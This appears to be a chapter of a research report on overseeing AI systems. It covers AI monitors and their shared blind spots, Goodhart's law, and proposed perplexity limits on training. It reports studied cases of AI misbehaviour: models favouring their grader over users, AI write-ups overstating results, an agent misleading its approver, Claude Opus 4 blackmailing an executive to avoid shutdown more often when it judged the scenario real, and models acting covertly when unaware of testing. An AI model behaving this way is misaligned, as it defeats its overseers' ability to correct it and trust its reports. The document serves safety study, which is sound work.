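Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets don't always work this way. They describe safety races in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others until regulation stopped them. They also say things went differently with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. So the two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about how often the company that deploys an AI system will bear the cost of its mistakes.

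### Narayanan's view in 2026

Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine learning conference, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it (writing and debugging the code), and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He says AI is compressing only the execution, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting.

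If he is right about the proportions, an engineer's output would rise by only half even if coding took no time, because the other two thirds of the work would remain. The fivefold rise in commits at Anthropic suggests a larger gain, although commits are a poor measure of finished work. Anthropic's Claude Code team has also cut human review, and no one on it keeps the whole program in mind anymore, so at least one leading team appears to be shortening the delivery part too.

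Narayanan's better evidence is about reliability. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those and mostly leave it alone. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, so someone has to check everything. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor coauthored a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

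He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without a person, and handling high-stakes tasks. This supports the claim that uncontrolled AI is unprofitable, but only until agents become more reliable. As errors become rarer, skipping the check becomes more profitable, including for companies that would bear little of the harm from the remaining errors.

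Narayanan thinks the framework holds unless there is some future break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

### What the critics say

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about patients without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. The paper cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Such informal use may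 bypass the audits and monitoring that an institution would set up.

The AI Futures Project accepts that control matters while AI systems are roughly as capable as people. It doubts that control would succeed with a much more capable system that was working against its overseers, and argues that developers would then need confidence in the system's goals. This objection would apply even if a company had to pay for every mistake, because spending more on checks wouldn't help if the checks didn't work.

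*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes the business argument. AI companies in a race have a reason to release systems that make errors if doing so gets them ahead, and a system that is right nearly every time could still cause a disaster. The essay also uses the example of chess, where for years a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

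Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed matters more than usual. The essay gives the counterexample of protein structure prediction, where progress had stalled at about 40% accuracy before an AI system reached about 90%. But Catalini and colleagues use the same field as an example of easy verification, because scientists can check a predicted structure without understanding how the AI arrived at it. People can therefore have a useful way to check an answer even when a machine is far better than they are at finding it.

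The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, asks why AI couldn't also learn to manage other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing this job and train models on the recordings. This is the codifier's curse applied to supervision, and neither forecast rules it out. If it worked, people would move from doing the work to controlling it only for a time, and would eventually do less of both.

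### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides have made their views hard to refute. Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that a machine takes over. In a guide to its thesis, AI as Normal Technology describes the core as a causal framework rather than any specific impact, so one failed prediction wouldn't count against it.

Under both forecasts, checking makes up a growing share of work, so a rise in that share wouldn't show which is right. At Anthropic, the share of sessions spent managing agents more than doubled, which fits either forecast. A more informative test would compare careful and careless companies in a field where results arrive slowly and nobody is legally liable for them, such as business advice or educational software.

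If companies that check less grow faster, and serious faults appear years later, that would support Catalini and colleagues. If those companies instead lose customers without any new law, and their rivals spend more on control, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. In fields where companies already pay for their mistakes, both groups would expect careful companies to do well, so that result would do little to help decide between their views.

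A third result would count against both. Independent audits, done after faults have had time to appear, might find no more harm at companies that removed their human checkers than at companies that kept them. The Claude Code team's falling reversion rate is a hint of this for software, but the team still has people approve its riskier changes.

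## Using AI systems to check AI systems

The Claude Code team can operate with little human review partly because AI reviewers read every change first. Other companies could do the same with almost any kind of work an agent produces. An AI checker reads all of it, and a person sees only the cases it flags or a summary it writes. People then don't have to review more as agents produce more, as long as the checker picks out the right things.

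### From the full record to a human verdict

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. At two minutes per action, people would need 333 hours to review each day's actions. Instead, an AI checker reads the log and scores each action for how suspicious it looks. A person then reviews the actions that score above a threshold and decides whether they were harmful.

The log that the checker reads may be incomplete, because agents can use tools that nobody logs. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) adds that models don't always write out the reasoning behind what they do. The checker may give a harmful action a low score, or the company may have set the threshold too high to catch it. A flagged action may also reach the human reviewer without its context, so the reviewer might see one odd payment but not the nine similar ones that make it alarming.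 A reviewer who has dismissed fifty false alarms that morning may also dismiss a real one.

Suppose the log covers 95% of the harmful actions. The checker flags 90% of those, along with 1% of the harmless actions, and the reviewer recognizes 80% of the harmful actions that reach them. With a stricter threshold, the checker would flag 70% of the logged harmful actions and 0.3% of the harmless ones.

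| | Alerts per day | Hours of review | Harmful actions caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, all alerts reviewed | 117 | 3.9 | 14 |
| Lower threshold, two hours of review | 117 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Stricter threshold, all alerts reviewed | 43 | 1.4 | 11 |

With the checker, review takes four hours instead of 333 and still catches most of the harm. The best threshold for flagging depends on the reviewer's available time as well as on the checker. If the reviewer has only two hours, the company catches more harm with a threshold that flags fewer cases.

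The reviewer sees every false alarm but no misses, so someone has to sample the actions that the checker passed. About two of the nearly 9,900 unflagged actions logged each day are harmful. A reviewer who read 300 unflagged actions a day, which would take ten hours, would come across a harmful one about every 17 days.

### What a second checker adds

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI model read the same log. If each checker misses 10% of the harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same cases, the share that gets past both is:

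both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same cases. With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 55 get past both checkers instead of 10. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for checkers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂:

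both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

These formulas assume that both checkers read everything and that either can alert a person. Running two models this way is expensive, so companies may prefer to use them in sequence. Lermen describes a proposal from Google DeepMind in which cheap monitors pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. In the simplest sequence, the second checker reads only what the first flags, so a person is alerted to a harmful action only if both flag it.

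| Correlation between misses | Missed if either checker can raise the alarm | Missed if the second sees only what the first flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When a second checker reviews only what the first one flags, it can reduce false alarms but can't recover anything the first one missed. A company that adds a stronger model at the end of such a chain may get far fewer alerts without catching any more harm.

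### Why similar models share blind spots

AI models learn from much of the same text, and companies often build several products on one base model. Two checkers that learned the same mistake will both miss it.

A small experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), shows that a checker can inherit a flaw from the model it is built on. The researchers used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe what is going on inside another model. They built one oracle on a model fixated on Italian food and another on a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation but worse at detecting its own base model's. Another 20 models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

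Models also share errors that nobody planted. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. But a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. Choosing a checker from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent.

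More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so two good checkers may still miss fewer errors than two poor ones. But another model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

### Nine judges with two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel of checkers adds. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges:

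effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine judges this gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli estimated that nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even on the 319 pairs where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

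The judges dated from 2024 and 2025. People also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the judges' "errors" are open to dispute. Human annotators' mistakes were correlated too, but less so, with an equivalent figure of 4.0 to 5.8 votes across Kohli's three main datasets.

### Choosing a more different checker

If similar models share blind spots, picking a checker from another family seems sensible. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, each judging the same true and false claims. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

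Mixing families made little difference to how many false claims got through. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. This is because part of the overlap in the formula comes from each checker's own error rate, which doesn't fall when the correlation does. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by testing the two models it plans to use than by checking who made them.

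Testing whether two models share errors usually requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They asked both models about opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody needs to look up which claim is true. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair agreed on in their written answers were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11%. The test misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

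Using a different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well ordinary language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, grade against a rubric. When one of the decision models was confidently wrong, the language models repeated nearly all of its errors, even with more effort, so passing cases from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains. The data couldn't show why. Both types may have read the rubric too literally, for example, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

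A second model can still be useful because it may assess the same code differently. In the developer's logs described earlier, another model reported serious bugs in more than half of the changes Claude had passed.

A checker may also favor work that resembles its own. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges preferred their own output. This could happen simply because a model that treats a certain style as good will write in that style and also reward it. The effect matters most when a person has corrected an agent's draft and the same model then chooses between the two versions, because it may undo the correction.

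### Judging a stronger system

The checker is often weaker than the system it checks, because companies want something cheap enough to read everything. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to judge other models' answers, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

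Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a stronger model gets the same 80 right plus another ten. The judge marks those ten answers as wrong. Both models are wrong on the last ten questions, and if they give the same wrong answer to six of them, the judge marks those six as right. The stronger model's score is then 86, close to its true score of 90, but 16 of the 100 verdicts are mistaken. A judge like this could track a model's average accuracy well enough and still be a poor guide to which answers to trust.

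These judges only compared answers. A checker that reads the stronger model's argument or runs its code has more evidence and may do much better.

People could also correct for a weak judge's bias by verifying some of the answers themselves. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human-verified answers needed by more than half. A company that needed 1,000 verified answers to estimate an agent's accuracy would still need at least 500, which is manageable but still requires substantial human work.

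AI can also help people decide what to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that takes claims two models have both accepted and ranks them by how likely they are to be false. A reviewer with time to check only the top 10% of the ranking would find that 31% to 48% of those claims were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% if they chose claims at random.

The detector did much worse on kinds of claims it hadn't seen in training. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one, fell from 0.82 to about 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A more accurate truth probe did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.90 on the same claims without any special training on shared errors. But there may be no stronger checker for a company's most capable model.

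### Relying on a summary

Flagging suspicious cases works when each case can be understood on its own. But people following a long research project need an account of all of it, and Lermen argues that they will increasingly have to get it from an AI system. He imagines 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, for a total of about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute get through about 100 million words a day, so the output would be roughly 10,000 times what they could read.

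If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of AI researchers grows with it, there would be about a million AI researchers for every human reader within four years. A summary short enough for a thousand people to read would then have to leave out 99.9999% of what the AI researchers wrote.

The calculation somewhat overstates the problem because, as with the agents at Anthropic, nobody would need to read most of this output. The director of a large laboratory doesn't read every notebook either. But the director can walk over to a bench and check the work, and the people who write the reports don't all share the same blind spots.

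A control chart is a summary too, since it reduces thousands of bottles to a few points. Engineers decide beforehand what it records, and the calculation is the same every time, whereas an AI summarizer itself selects what is important enough to include. The reader can look up any failed test the summary mentions, but if it mentions none, the reader can't tell whether there were no failures or the summarizer left them out.

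*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its staff's real tasks. In one test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A completely accurate summary of its report could still have passed on the mistake, so someone had to look at how GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment.

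AI write-ups of experiments can be as slanted as those by people with an interest in the result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the research was going better than it was.

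People can test a summarizer by closely reading random passages from the full record and checking whether the summary left out anything serious. But even if they checked 300 passages and found no serious omissions, the rule of three would still allow up to 10,000 in a record of a million passages. Planting faults in the record would be a quicker way to test whether the summarizer reports problems people already know to look for.

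Lermen also points out a circularity. Automated oversight needs a reliable overseer whose aims match those of the people relying on it, and building such a system is one goal of alignment research. If AI systems do that research, people need a reliable overseer to judge the work that is supposed to produce one.

### When checking is easier than producing

The best reply to all this is that checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. If enough of the agents' work is like this, a weak checker can oversee a much stronger system, and the checker's blind spots hardly matter.

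Mathematical proof is the strongest case. A mathematician or an AI model can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that every step follows from the ones before it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with asking another language model for its opinion. A proof assistant such as Lean applies fixed rules and gives the same verdict every time. It doesn't learn from the text that trained the AI model, so the two have no reason to share mistakes. The check is equally valid however the model found the proof, and whether or not anyone could have found it without AI.

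Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s is more than a hundred pages long, and few people can follow it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had built a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). A longer proof takes more computer time to check but no more human time, so this kind of verification can keep up with almost any amount of output.

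People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted. The proof assistant would also accept a proof that covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved in the 17th century. A reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement and any assumptions the proof adds. These checks are much less work than following the proof, but they require someone who understands the mathematics.

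Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For a payment system, they might require that no refund exceed the price of the purchase. An agent could write a program that loses the company money by refunding the same purchase twice. The program would still provably meet the requirement, because each refund is within the limit.

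Even so, a specification reduces how much people have to read. A page of requirements might cover 50,000 lines of code, and people don't have to reread it when agents rewrite the code unless the requirements change. Human work then grows with the number of new requirements rather than the amount of code. If agents also write the specifications, people have to read those.

Much of what agents do has no formal specification. Nobody can formally define what makes a contract fair or a research question worth asking. Tests and physical experiments can fill part of the gap by showing whether a program runs or a new compound exists. Ding and colleagues found that builders of AI research systems often don't provide the material for even an ordinary check. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

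## When a good measurement hides a bad result

The payment program that refunds the same purchase twice would pass its formal check every time, because the check tests the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. The check is accurate, and the company could run it a million times a day without catching the double refund. Even accurate and plentiful measurement can mislead people when they measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what they want.

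### Four ways a proxy fails

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the general version that most people know as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

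The mildest case is selection on noise. If a company tries 50 agents on a test and keeps the top scorer, part of that agent's lead is luck, so it will probably do worse at work than on the test.

Proxies can also fail at extreme values. In an ordinary herd, a cow that gives plenty of milk is usually healthy, since illness cuts her yield. But breeders who selected for very high yields got cows that were more prone to mastitis and lameness.

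Sometimes people improve a measurement without fixing the underlying problem. For example, a temperature sensor can alert a farmer to a cow's infection by detecting her fever. A drug that lowers her temperature will stop the alerts without curing the infection.

The last is deliberate gaming. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The test equipment measured the exhaust correctly, but US regulators said in 2015 that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

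### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose an item's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An item scores 3. It could have a true value of 3 and no error, or a true value of 0 and an error of 3, but each of these requires one very unusual number. Two moderately unusual numbers are a likelier explanation. The general formula is:

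expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here that gives 3 × 1 / (1 + 1), or 1.5. On average, half of a high score is luck.

Measuring the item again helps if the new error is independent of the old one. The average of *n* measurements then has 1/*n* of the error variance of a single measurement. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) / *n*, which never falls below ρ however large *n* is.

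| Number of measurements, averaging 3 | Expected true value, independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 2.70 | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.99 | 1.50 |

Adding more measurements doesn't help with a quality that none of them captures. Suppose a company wants a program that works today and that engineers can still change next year, but all its tests check only whether the program works. The company would learn almost nothing from a thousand more tests about how hard the program will be to change. The extra tests might even make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying employees for the measurable part of a job can draw their effort away from the rest.

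Choosing by a noisy score is still better than choosing at random, and with ordinary noise, choosing from more items gives better results. That can change if a few scores are badly wrong. Suppose a measurement fault gives one item in 1,000 a score of 10 whatever its true value, and someone always picks the top scorer.

| Items to choose from | Average true value of the top scorer, ordinary noise | With one faulty score in 1,000 |
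|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Someone choosing among ten items would hardly ever encounter the fault, but with 10,000 items they would almost certainly pick one with a faulty score and do no better than choosing at random. A measurement that worked well for people for years can therefore fail when a machine starts searching many more options.

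### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He points out that trial and error works only when the results are easy to measure. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, a city can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a company can measure its customers' reported satisfaction more easily than whether it has improved their lives.

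Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it advances measurable goals more than others. Companies and governments that use it gain an advantage. They pursue proxies such as profit or reported crime, which work well at first. When a proxy fails, people notice and add a rule. But as the systems get better at producing whatever people measure, including people's own impressions, the failures become harder to notice. Christiano expects a gradual loss of control in which most indicators keep improving.

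One objection is that institutions have always used bad proxies and often corrected them. If police officers discourage victims from reporting crimes, the city can survey residents. Christiano accepts that such fixes will work for a while, but he worries that because the survey is also a measurement, a powerful enough system could learn to influence the answers. This is possible, but the essay doesn't estimate how quickly systems would learn to do this compared with how quickly people would improve their surveys.

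A more recent objection is that AI models now understand that fewer reports don't mean fewer crimes. People could ask a model to judge the harder question of whether crime has fallen and train other systems on its verdicts, which would probably be a better proxy than a count of reports. But a system trained this way is rewarded for favorable verdicts, so it can learn to exploit any error in the judge's reasoning. It also won't necessarily learn to pursue the goal as the judge understands it.

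Proxies are also often good enough. Training on checkable answers has produced models that write correct mathematical proofs, and once a proof assistant has checked a proof, nobody needs to worry that it merely looks right. Christiano's argument is much more convincing where results take years to arrive, or where the system can influence the person who judges it.

### When the product learns from the inspection

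In reinforcement learning, AI developers use measurements to change how a model behaves. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, and its scoring mistakes also affect the behavior the model learns.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and the grader passes every correct answer. One version admits that it failed the other 20. Another claims success on all 100, and the grader catches 16 of its 20 false claims and passes the other four. The honest version passes 80 tasks and the dishonest one passes 84. Training that rewards passes will favor the dishonest version, even though it solves no more tasks and the grader catches most of its false claims.

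The developer can fix this by deducting points for each false claim the grader catches. With one point for a pass and a deduction of *k*, the 20 false claims earn 4 − 16*k* points, which is a net loss once *k* exceeds a quarter of a point. If the grader caught only 10% of false claims, the 20 claims would earn 18 − 2*k* points, and the deduction would have to exceed nine points. Even a large deduction doesn't discourage a kind of false claim that the grader never catches.

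Researchers can't easily tell whether a model wants to help its users or to satisfy its grader, because in most tasks the same answer does both. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by teaching versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another, then observing which they did. The versions came from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training.

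Later versions sided with the grader more often. If reinforcement learning had only made the model more skilled, there would be no obvious reason for this shift. The experiment covers one training run and uses an artificial conflict, so it can't show how often a finished product with safety training would do the same. But it is direct evidence that a model can learn a general habit of pleasing its grader.

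A person who approves an agent's work is also a kind of grader. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had tried to mislead such a person.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, though no engineer programmed the models to. In an experiment for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did so in 55% of the runs where it had concluded the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it had concluded the situation was a test.

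Those two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues addressed this by altering what the models' written reasoning said about being tested. Models took more covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning showed less awareness of being tested. The researchers had trained o3 to avoid covert actions, which cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more aware of tests, so part of that improvement might disappear in real use.

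Running more tests doesn't correct this kind of error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests, and it recognizes 90% of tests. The developer will measure a failure rate of about 0.6%. A million more tests would bring the result closer to 0.6%, while the rate in real use stayed at 5%.

### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies now face the problem of proxies in deciding how fast to proceed. Several of their leaders have called for slower progress, which requires an agreed measure of how far the technology has come. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as that measure. He argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text.

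That stage is pretraining. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, researchers take a text the model hasn't seen and look up the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better predictor would score lower.

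Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models scoring in that range to be better at recognizing tests, which would make the milestone harder to reach.

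A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal backs perplexity as the shared measure but doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies comply.

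Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, and Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

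Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: loss doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining, companies could manipulate it, and the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning.

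The evidence for the first drawback is strong. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from Kaplan's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only this measure would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

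Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a line to data from 19 reasoning models with public weights, predicting a model's score on a general capability index from its log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

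*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how perplexity could be manipulated with the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z.

An auditor would notice that, but a subtler version could be enough. Suppose one token in 1,000 of the test text is a rare symbol, and a company trains its model to give that symbol a probability 500 million times too low. This adds 20 to −ln(*p*) for those tokens, which raises the average by 0.02. The model would score 0.70 instead of 0.68 but be just as good at almost everything. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI's models take about seven weeks to improve by 0.02.

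Companies can also get different scores without trying to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with −ln(*p*) adding up to 1,000 for each. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they average 0.77 and 0.59 per token. Dividing by the number of words instead would fix this. The remedy is less clear when a company changes its training objective for good reasons and its perplexity rises. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

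Kaplan's third drawback is the most serious, because the limit could make AI less safe. Companies might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to please its grader. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then advance very quickly once someone relaxed the limit or broke it.

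They still support the proposal, since a delay would be valuable even if companies later made up some of the lost ground. They also expect the rules to improve once a standard exists. The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki wants limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track loss along with models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee agents' actions and how companies divide their computing power.

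A sudden fall in loss is a good reason to examine a model more closely. But a company that had stayed below the limit would still need to test directly for dangerous abilities, because a steady loss is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that doesn't require measuring a model's ability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. An outsider with access to the company's records could check the dates fairly easily, but the company could follow the rule without anyone learning enough about the model in that time.

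### Can anyone see dangerous abilities coming?

Other researchers share Pachocki's uncertainty about which abilities will appear next. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score on OpenAI's graph. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, goes further and argues that people cannot monitor advanced AI systems well enough to predict some of their abilities before they emerge.

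He defines monitorability as a function:

M(A): I → P(U)

An AI system is highly monitorable if, for every input it might receive, an observer can accurately predict which advanced abilities, if any, it will show. Even 20 possible abilities allow 1,048,576 combinations, including the one in which none appears.

Safety doesn't require a complete forecast of a system's abilities, though plausibly no advanced system is highly monitorable by that standard. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't need to predict its ability to write poetry. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict some specific abilities, so his conclusion that some will come as a surprise doesn't mean that the dangerous ones will.

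He also cites a theorem by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, which shows that no method can tell, for every robot program, whether the robot will obey given rules in any interaction. Engineers can still prove that a particular program meets a particular requirement, and they can design programs to make such proofs easier. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model's general behavior, but that is a limit of current methods and doesn't follow from the theorem.

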